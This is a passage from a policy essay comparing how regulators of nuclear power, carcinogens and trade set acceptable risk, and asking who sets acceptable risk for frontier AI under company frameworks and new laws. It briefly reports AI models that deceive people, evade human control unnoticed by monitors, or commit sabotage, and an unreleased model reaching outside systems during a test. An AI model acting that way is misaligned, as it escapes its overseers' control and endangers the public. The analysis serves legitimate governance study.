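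The target combines a value judgment about one-in-a-million risks with an assumption about low doses that, as Weinberg pointed out, nobody can feasibly test. Someone who thinks the target is too strict could be objecting to either. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government agreed that the target was too cautious but left both the radiation model and the tolerability framework in place. Fingleton had told ministers that the judgment about tolerable risk was theirs to make, but they left it to an independent panel of experts, which would define the framework's terms for the nuclear industry by June 2026. The government said it would take further action if the result was unsatisfactory.

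*Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September. Meanwhile, ONR had gone ahead with a consultation on the principles its inspectors use to assess safety. *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026) gives the closing date as 18 September, so the public apparently had to comment on the principles before seeing the definitions that the principles were meant to reflect.

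The phrase "gross disproportion" is also disputed. Fingleton quotes a Supreme Court judge, Lord Mance, who called it "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", and recommends requiring only what is proportionate. If that meant an owner could refuse any measure that cost more than its benefit, the chemical plant's owner would no longer have to buy the £50 million containment system, and about four more people would die over 40 years, even though no risk estimate had changed. The government plans to define the term in legislation, which would at least give Parliament a chance to debate it.

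*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, raises a different concern, that the reforms might weaken regulatory independence. Under the division of labour, ministers could set the tolerable level of risk as long as they left the estimates alone. Keeping the two tasks separate may be hard in practice, because ONR's inspectors judge both how large a risk is and whether an owner has done enough about it. A government that badly wants new power stations has a motive to influence both judgments.

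### The American safety goals

The US Congress gave its nuclear regulators even less guidance. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define it. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history of its goals, regulators approved reactors for years without directly addressing how safe was safe enough. Until 1975, they had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy more clearly.

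The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed trial safety goals in 1980. The history describes choosing such criteria as a "predominantly social and political task", though reactor specialists wrote the first draft. They proposed spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to prevent an early death. They also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as about 4,000 deaths. The committee had reactor accidents in mind, but if the same formula were applied to eight billion deaths, extinction would count as nearly 100 times its death toll.

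In 1981, the NRC held two workshops where people from industry, universities and public interest groups discussed ethical and political issues as well as technical ones. It published draft goals for comment in 1982, revised them, tried them out for two years and adopted a final version in 1986. That version has two general goals. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of other ways of generating electricity. The second goal compares options, as Fischhoff recommends.

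To measure progress, the NRC adopted a standard later known as the 0.1% rule. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so this limit comes to about 1 in 2 million per year. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. About 2 in 1,000 Americans died of cancer each year, so this limit comes to about 1 in 500,000 per year.

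Many industry commenters had wanted a limit of 1%, ten times the 0.1% that the NRC chose. The NRC explained that 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. The choice of 0.1% is a reasonable value judgment, and 0.2% would have been equally reasonable. Earlier drafts had averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles instead of 10. That would have made the limit easier to meet, because the area is 25 times larger and includes many people who would be barely exposed.

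The goals have never been binding rules. During the two-year trial, the NRC did not allow anyone to argue about them at its hearings, so residents could not oppose a licence by arguing that a plant failed the 0.1% goal. But Travers (2001) told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the goals had influenced later decisions, especially the guidelines for deciding when existing plants needed safety improvements.

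### Significant risk and the benzene case

In 1978, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia. The agency assumed that no level of exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it chose the lowest limit it considered feasible. It did not estimate how many lives the change would save.

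The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the justices, held that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, and that OSHA had to show that a risk was "significant" before regulating it. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. He acknowledged that this decision would rest "largely on policy considerations", but OSHA needed substantial evidence for its estimate of the risk.

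The ruling also put the burden of proof on the agency, which is one way to handle Rudner's problem of inductive risk. If nobody knows whether a chemical is dangerous, workers bear the risk while the agency gathers proof. Four dissenting justices thought the court had replaced the view of regulation Congress had enacted with its own.

Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote to strike down the limit, but for a different reason. He thought Congress had avoided deciding how to weigh workers' lives against the cost of protecting them, and had no right to pass that decision to an agency. He wrote that elected representatives must make "the hard choices, and not the filling in of the blanks". No other justice joined his opinion.

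OSHA then calculated that exposure at the old limit over a 45-year working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million, the limit the court had rejected. It imposed that limit again in 1987. The remaining risk was ten times the figure Stevens had used as an example of a significant risk, but the law does not require OSHA to set a stricter limit than is feasible.

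### Vinyl chloride and the order of decisions

A second American ruling concerned when an agency may consider cost. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to limit hazardous pollutants with an "ample margin of safety". The agency had dropped a plan to tighten its limits on vinyl chloride because of the expense and technical difficulty. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had considered these factors too early in its decision.

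The agency first had to decide what level of risk was safe, considering only health. Like Stevens, the judges said that safe did not mean free of risk, and they told the head of the agency to decide which risks were "acceptable in the world in which we live". The agency could consider cost only after that, when deciding how much further to reduce the risk to provide an ample margin of safety.

The two steps prevent a company from arguing that a deadly level of pollution is safe because cleanup would be expensive. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a risk is acceptable only in comparison with the alternatives. *Acceptable risk* notes that the ruling leaves out any benefits cheaper production might bring to society. It also contrasts the ruling with a presidential order requiring cost-benefit analysis of major regulations. That analysis counts total costs and benefits but ignores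 who bears or receives them.

Fischhoff reads the ruling as calling for the standard that the public would endorse if it fully understood the choice. On that reading, the head of the agency must work out what people would consent to, but need not ask them. The agency surveyed existing standards as part of its attempt to work this out. In 1989 it settled on a presumption that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person was acceptable. It would also try to keep the risk below 1 in a million for as many people as possible. Congress preserved this approach when it rewrote the law in 1990, so elected representatives eventually endorsed a number that officials had chosen.

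The British and American figures are easier to compare as annual risks:

| Standard | Chance of death per year | What the figure does |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | 1 in 1,000 | Sets a maximum |
| HSE, public | 1 in 10,000 | Sets a maximum |
| OSHA, using Stevens's example over 45 years | 1 in 45,000 | Justifies regulation |
| NRC, cancer | 1 in 500,000 | Sets a goal |
| EPA, lifetime limit over 70 years | 1 in 700,000 | Presumes acceptability, before cost |
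| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | Ends the duty to pay for improvements |
| NRC, prompt death | 1 in 2,000,000 | Sets a goal |

British and American regulators use figures for risk to the public that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million. Much of the difference arises because HSE's figure is a maximum and the NRC's are goals. British owners must usually reduce the risk well below HSE's maximum, so it is less lax than it looks beside the NRC's goals. Anyone who applies one of these figures to AI would also need to apply the duties that go with it.

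These limits all apply to each individual's risk of death, whether people would die separately or together. If AI developers had to keep the annual chance of extinction below 0.1% of the ordinary death rate, the limit would be about 8 in a million. That looks strict for an individual, but across the world it would allow 64,000 expected deaths per year, as well as the possible end of humanity.

### Precaution in the European Union

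European institutions have been more explicit that politicians should decide. In its *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission explained how it would act when evidence suggested a danger but scientists could not determine the risk with enough certainty. It first wanted a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, that identified the uncertainty at each stage. But it wrote that judging what level of risk is acceptable for society "is an eminently political responsibility".

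The Commission also set conditions for these political decisions. It said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, consistent with similar measures, based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting or not acting, and reviewed as new evidence comes in. Doing nothing could be the right response, but the Commission treated that as a political decision too.

A court tested these ideas two years later. Farmers had long added small amounts of antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Some scientists feared that one of these drugs, Pfizer's virginiamycin, would breed bacteria resistant to related drugs in human medicine. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. National ministers, meeting as the Council of the European Union, banned it anyway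 in 1998, along with three other antibiotics.

The Court of First Instance ruled against Pfizer in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (case T-13/99, 2002), holding that EU institutions could reject their scientific advisers' conclusions. The judges wrote that the advisers had scientific legitimacy but "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities". They added, "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." This reasoning is very close to step 3 of the four-step argument.

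The judges also held that ministers could not ban a product because of a purely hypothetical danger or demand zero risk. If ministers rejected their advisers' opinion, they had to give reasons based on evidence of at least equal scientific weight. In this case, the ministers had relied on findings in the committee's own report and on other scientific studies. The court therefore let politicians decide how much uncertainty about antibiotic resistance was tolerable, as long as they based their decision on scientific evidence.

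OSHA lost the benzene case because it had not shown that the risk was significant, while the EU won against Pfizer without having to prove that virginiamycin harmed anyone. The laws and evidence differed, but the courts also treated errors differently. The American justices were more worried about needless regulation, and the European judges gave ministers more room to worry about missed dangers. Proof that AI poses an extinction risk may never come in time, so the choice of how much proof to require before regulating could matter more than any numerical limit.

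### Trade law and different levels of protection

Countries that choose different levels of acceptable risk can come into conflict over trade. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, in force since 1995, lets each member choose its own "appropriate level" of protection. Many members call this the "acceptable level of risk", according to a note in the agreement. In return, members must base their measures on a scientific risk assessment, though they can act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient.

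Australia had banned imports of fresh salmon to keep out fish diseases, and Canada complained. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that choosing the level of protection was "a prerogative of the Member concerned" and that a country could even choose zero risk. Australia still lost, because its officials had listed diseases that might arrive without properly assessing how likely they were. They had also allowed imports of bait herring and live ornamental fish that seemed at least as dangerous as the salmon, and a country may not be strict only about fish that compete with its own.

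The EU lost a similar case that year over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, because no adequate risk assessment supported the ban. It kept the ban so European consumers could still avoid a risk they did not want, but the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs that cost European exporters money.

This arrangement suits risks that a country can stop at its border. If Australia refuses salmon and New Zealand accepts it, each can have the level of protection it wants. But refusing imports would not eliminate a country's risk from a superintelligence built elsewhere.

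### A separate step for the judgment

Officials disagree about where the judgment of acceptability belongs. The Red Book counted it as part of risk management. In the Pfizer case, the judges included it in risk assessment, although they warned against confusing it with the scientific part. The International Risk Governance Council, a nonprofit, made it a separate stage in a 2005 white paper, *Risk Governance*, written by the sociologist Ortwin Renn.

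Renn's framework begins with pre-assessment, in which the people involved agree on what the problem is. In the second stage, appraisal, scientists estimate the risk and social scientists study what worries people about it. In the third stage, somebody judges whether the risk is acceptable, tolerable if reduced, or intolerable, much as in HSE's three bands. The final stage, management, is choosing and carrying out measures. Communication continues throughout.

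The white paper puts the judgment between assessment and management because the judgment depends on both evidence and values. Renn divides it into two parts. Experts first summarise the evidence in a risk profile. Then, in what he calls risk evaluation, society weighs the profile against benefits, alternatives and other concerns. Making the judgment a separate stage gives officials less opportunity to hide a value judgment inside an estimate, or to treat it as already settled when they discuss safety measures. But scientists can still make value judgments during the appraisal, as the pathologists did when they counted rat tumours.

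Renn also recommends varying participation by the type of risk. Agency staff can handle simple, familiar risks. Outside experts should join them when the causes are complex, and industry and the groups directly affected should also take part when the evidence is very uncertain. He recommends the widest public debate for risks he calls ambiguous, where people can agree on the evidence but disagree about what it means or which values apply. AI catastrophe is both uncertain and ambiguous, so it would call for about the most participation he recommends. But the white paper isn't legally binding, and a government can adopt its vocabulary without holding the debate.

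### Whether delegation leaves the decision with the public

Elected politicians rarely chose the levels of risk in these cases, so Davis's phrase "the public or its representatives" is only loosely accurate. Congress told the NRC to provide adequate protection, and the NRC's unelected commissioners decided that this meant aiming for a risk of about 1 in 2 million. A voter who disagreed could write to the NRC or vote for a different member of Congress, but neither was likely to change the figure.

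Delegating to an agency still has advantages over a direct vote, since the agency can apply similar standards to many hazards. HSE and the NRC also published their numbers and reasons, which allowed Barnes and Fingleton to criticize them. A legislature that left every decision to private companies might never learn what level of risk the companies accepted.

In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, Gillette and Krier (1990) describe critics who want agencies to have more power. These critics argue that judges and juries share the public's exaggerated fear of new technology and should defer to expert agencies. They warn that courts that treat nuclear power or vaccines harshly can leave people exposed to older and greater dangers. Gillette and Krier reply that the critics haven't shown that agencies would do better than courts, but they are equally sceptical of proposals to manage such risks through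 participatory democracy.

Their scepticism is a useful warning against comparing real agencies with an ideal public. The NRC's workshops included public interest groups, but these were not a cross-section of Americans. HSE published every comment it received on its tolerability document, but people who comment on nuclear regulation are unusually interested in it. Consultation can expose a weak argument or a forgotten option, but it cannot show what most people would accept, and an agency is still free to disagree with the public after consulting it.

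Delegation can satisfy the public's claim if the claim is only that its representatives should be able to authorise the decision and take it back. Congress came close to this standard in 1990, when it reviewed and kept the EPA's approach to hazardous air pollutants. British ministers have the power to do the same with tolerable risk, though so far they have mostly passed the task to others. None of these procedures satisfies a claim that the public itself should choose the level of risk.

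Even the weaker version depends on having time to correct mistakes. HSE could tighten its standard for new reactors after an inquiry, and OSHA could return with better evidence seven years after losing in court, although workers may have died in the meantime. Nobody could revise a limit on extinction risk after it proved too loose, so a legislature would have to examine the number before anyone relied on it. No other justice joined Rehnquist's opinion in the benzene case, but it is more persuasive here, because deciding what chance of killing everyone is worth taking could hardly count as filling in a detail of a statute.

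## Who sets the acceptable level of AI risk today

No legislature has yet set a limit of this kind for AI. The companies that build frontier AI decide for themselves whether a new model's risk is acceptable, and the laws that cover them mostly require them to explain how they decide.

### From test results to release

Before releasing a model, a company usually tests what the model can do, compares the results with capability thresholds it wrote in advance, adds the safeguards those thresholds call for, judges how much risk is left, and decides whether to go ahead.

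In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main rules for severe risks, the company may not release a model that reaches even the lower "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

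OpenAI makes value judgments at two main points in this process. When it writes the thresholds, it decides which abilities are dangerous enough to need safeguards. When its leaders approve a release, they decide how far the risk must be reduced. Security experts can tell them how often a safeguard fails, but that expertise doesn't settle how many failures the public should accept.

Testing also involves some judgment. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules. The company writes there that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. That is a cautious answer to Rudner's question about which mistake would be worse.

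According to a section of the same document, OpenAI decides whether to accept "systemic" risks (risks of severe, large-scale harm) by considering how likely and how large the harm would be, whether the safeguards are good enough, and what margin of safety to allow. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what might change that conclusion. But the document never gives the acceptable level. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept a 1 in 10 chance of such an incident or only a 1 in 10 million chance.

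The rules are least settled where the possible harm is greatest. OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control, ranging from a model that deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios to one that outperforms leading experts and could evade human control without monitors reliably noticing. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and admitted that its safety rules were out of date. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company now trains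 frontier models without live internet access, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and reviews each model before it moves to the next stage. These controls could greatly reduce the risk, but they don't settle how large a risk would justify an order to halt.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star". Even for an excellent safety case, somebody has to choose what level of risk counts as safe enough.

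Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works in a similar way. Its Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels", and in the 2025 version an internal governance body judges whether the case for safety is adequate before general release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are ready. Such a commitment specifies what the company will do when it reaches a threshold, but the company still sets the threshold.

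### Anthropic's change of standard

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the original 2023 version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

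Anthropic replaced this standard in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had aimed to reduce the "absolute" risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now thinks this could backfire, because if it paused while less careful rivals carried on, they would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

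Under the policy, Anthropic now aims for benefits that exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large". This approach has some merit, since Fischhoff argued that people accept options, never risks in isolation. But Anthropic estimates the benefits and costs, decides how to weigh them, and earns money if it goes ahead. Even if the total benefits exceed the total costs, some people could end up much worse off, which is why Hansson wanted a system of risk-taking to benefit each person exposed.

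Anthropic defines AI abilities quite precisely. One threshold applies if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive costs (within a factor of five), or if automating AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The thresholds include no comparable figure for the chance of a catastrophe. Under the industry-wide recommendations, each developer should instead make a "strong argument", for example that its AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

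Words like "strong" are too vague for a reader to compare a risk with any limit. In the headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed, meaning that in many situations they pursue goals their developers did not intend. It calls catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose that "somewhat likely" means 60% and that unmitigated misalignment would end in catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the chance of catastrophe is 2%. If it means 0.1%, the chance is 1 in 2,500. Aaronson would just about accept a 2% risk in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions, but both figures exceed Compton's limit of three in a million.

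In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its management meant to keep the company to its public mission, to request external reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. The reviewers may catch errors in the reports' arguments, but the company still decides whether the risk is worth taking.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Companies often judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much it would add to dangers that already exist. That amount depends on what they compare the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline when it asks whether a model would help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

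A fixed baseline date keeps the comparison useful for longer. If a company instead compared each model with the best one already on the market, it might find very little extra risk every time. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1%, and each new model raises it by a tenth. The next model brings the chance to 1.1%, so its developer can truthfully report an addition of 0.1 percentage points. After 24 such releases, the chance is nearly 10%. A comparison with the original baseline would show this roughly tenfold increase.

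A developer that relies on marginal risk alone can accept a large total risk without ever deciding to. Its baseline already includes whatever risk existed before, so it never has to state how much total risk is acceptable. This is one way to skip the planning step in established standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that these standards recommend setting criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before estimating the risk and comparing the estimate with the criteria. The paper warns that emerging practices in frontier AI do not fully match such processes and may even undermine them.

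Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. If anyone can download a model that gives the same dangerous instructions, withholding another one protects nobody. Anthropic reasons in a similar way about pausing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the company continues and 6% if it drops out and leaves the field to less careful rivals. Continuing is safer than dropping out alone. But a government could also stop everyone, so being the safer of those two options doesn't make 5% acceptable. A company that takes its rivals' behaviour as given ignores that third option.

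### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI had already proposed a way to make the acceptance decision explicit. They noted that a company necessarily accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, but found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. In 2018, Google had promised to go ahead with risky applications only where "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", which Koessler and colleagues count as a risk threshold, though a very vague one. Capability thresholds were more common, but it was unclear whether they kept the risk to an acceptable level.

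They recommend that a company first set a limit on the likelihood and severity of a harm. It would then trace how AI could lead to that harm, and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those abilities would become its capability thresholds. Staff would base decisions mainly on these thresholds, because they can test a model's abilities far more reliably than they can estimate its risk.

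Some invented figures show how this would work. Suppose 200 people a year with basic scientific training try to make a biological weapon, and none of them could succeed without AI. A model that gave each a 1 in 10,000 chance of success would create about a 2% chance of an attack each year. What the company has to do about it depends on the limit:

| Highest yearly chance of an attack | Safeguards needed once a model makes each attempt this likely to succeed | Attempts to block if the model makes success 1 in 10,000 |
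|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 20,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 200,000 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 2,000,000 | 99.5% |

Testers can study how much a model helps a novice, and an intelligence agency might estimate how many people would try, but neither has the expertise to choose between the rows.

Whoever sets the acceptable level of AI risk has to settle three trade-offs, according to Koessler and colleagues. The first is how to weigh harms against benefits, since a model that helps 200 would-be attackers might also help thousands of vaccine researchers. The second is how much weight to give the drawbacks of safeguards, since blocking 99.5% of attacks might mean refusing many innocent questions from biologists. The third is how to handle uncertainty. If the best estimate of a model's risk is 0.05% but the true figure could be 0.5%, whether the model meets a 0.1% limit depends on which figure is used.

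Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They also warn that a limit could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. But a limit written in advance makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then persuade itself that the risk is acceptable. They think companies can start experimenting with such limits, but that regulators are "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Regulators already set numerical limits for aircraft and nuclear plants.

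Progress since then has been slow. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". The wording allowed them to base these thresholds on a model's capabilities instead of on risk estimates, and most of the thresholds they have published since do so. OpenAI now has a formal procedure for accepting a risk, but it doesn't give a figure for how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic no longer aims for an acceptable absolute level of risk.

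### A survey of experts

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set thresholds. They invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to a network that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

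| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

The least popular of the 98 statements was that AI companies alone should set thresholds. One of the most popular, with an average score of 1.54, was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. Participants also expected that companies might play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

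Participants were less sure about the public. Support for input from academic and research institutions averaged 1.43, compared with 1.12 for AI companies, 1.04 for the people most affected by the risks and 0.66 for the public. Some participants thought that the public, including those most affected, often lacked the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason to keep laypeople from estimating how well a safeguard works, but a much weaker reason to keep them from deciding how much risk to accept. The survey results don't distinguish between these two roles, because "thresholds" included limits on computing power and capabilities as well as risk.

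Participants gave lukewarm support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring them from the risks people take in everyday life (−0.02), as Starr did. Private-sector participants were also neutral about the main idea in Koessler and colleagues' proposal, that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else tended to support it (0.70). Only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, so this gap is suggestive at best.

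Schuett and colleagues combined the survey with a public consultation on the OECD's AI website, which drew 45 participants. When discussing how to set thresholds, twelve stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation. One complained that, for thresholds based on risk, "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The consultation doesn't show what the wider public thinks, because it had so few participants and at least three of them had also taken the survey.

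If step 3 of the argument is right, AI experts have no special authority on who should decide either. Their answers matter mainly as evidence of how current practice looks to people familiar with it. Few of them would let the companies set the thresholds.

### Laws that leave the level to the developer

The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and gives its developer extra duties. Koessler and colleagues quote the Act's requirement that measures to manage those risks be "proportionate to the risks" and take into account their severity and probability. The Act doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability.

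The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign it must define tiers of systemic risk, mostly in terms of what models can do, and explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must allow a margin of safety and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. Each company proposes and justifies its own tiers, and officials can question its reasoning. The Code therefore regulates how companies decide without setting the level of risk they may accept. This differs from the Commission's position in 2000, which was that politicians should judge what risk is acceptable.

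In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The framework recommends that organisations define their own "risk tolerances" and does not prescribe one. According to Koessler and colleagues, it gives organisations little guidance on how to set them. NIST advises developers to stop, at least temporarily, when a system presents catastrophic risks, but leaves them to judge how likely a catastrophe must be before they stop.

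California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it sets no numerical probability. A developer that openly accepted a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident could apparently comply, as long as it published its framework, followed it and met the law's reporting duties.

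New York came closer to setting a limit. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers, and later perhaps courts, would still have decided what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that made it more like California's law.

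GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. Legislators required companies to write documents similar to those they had already written voluntarily, and continued to let developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. One benefit is that outsiders can now compare what companies promise with what they do. But elected representatives have a weaker role here than Congress had in 1990, when it reviewed the EPA's approach to cancer risk.

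Congress has not set an acceptable level of risk from AI. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with the kind of access its employees have. In a November 2026 essay, the company's chief executive mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that advocated similar steps. Such evaluators could produce much better risk estimates, but somebody would still have to decide whether an estimate was too high.

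### Calls to pace the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, followed an essay from earlier in the autumn in which Dario Amodei proposed slowing down enough to build AI safely. The first essay recommended that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Part 2 outlines possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would develop its own successors without people.

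OpenAI made similar proposals. In September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay urging "extreme caution". A later OpenAI policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, supported pacing AI development through joint action by the leading laboratories and government intervention, and promised detailed proposals soon.

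Amodei objects to asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks as if developers were throwing "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He writes that careful developers can change the odds and, with the right choices, make the risks "very small". This is a fair criticism of calculations, such as Jones's, that treat the risk as fixed. But some risk remains after every precaution, and among people who agree that it should be very small, one may mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

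Amodei also considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Under this plan, a few people at the company would have to notice that the risk had become unacceptable by a standard they had chosen, and then give up an enormous business.

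In November, Pachocki suggested a more specific limit. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, he wants laboratories to agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a score that is lower the better a model guesses the next piece of text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, and each drop brought new abilities. Developers would not go past a limit until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools to monitor it.

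A shared perplexity score would make it easier to see how far each laboratory had got. But it is a less direct measure of risk than a capability threshold, because people would have to infer dangerous abilities from perplexity, and then harm from those abilities. Pachocki doesn't propose a number for the limit, and choosing one would require somebody to decide how much danger the next improvement was worth. His condition for exceeding the limit covers only the scientific half of the Statement on Superintelligence, which also requires public buy-in.

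The companies disagree about what one of them should do alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, while Anthropic changed its policy because it thinks the safest course depends on what rivals do. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, supported "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Even a superintelligence that was certain to be harmless could exceed such a limit, so the limit would express a view about what kind of world people should live in, as well as about the odds of a catastrophe, and AI developers have no special authority to decide that either.

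### The companies' case for deciding themselves

A legislature could decide once, or ask an agency to decide, the highest chance of extinction that people would accept, and let developers and inspectors update everything else. Companies can argue that regulators are too slow, and few legislatures could have kept up with Anthropic, which issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. But the parts that go out of date are mostly the tests, the safeguards and the list of dangerous abilities. The acceptable chance of extinction need not change because a new model comes out.

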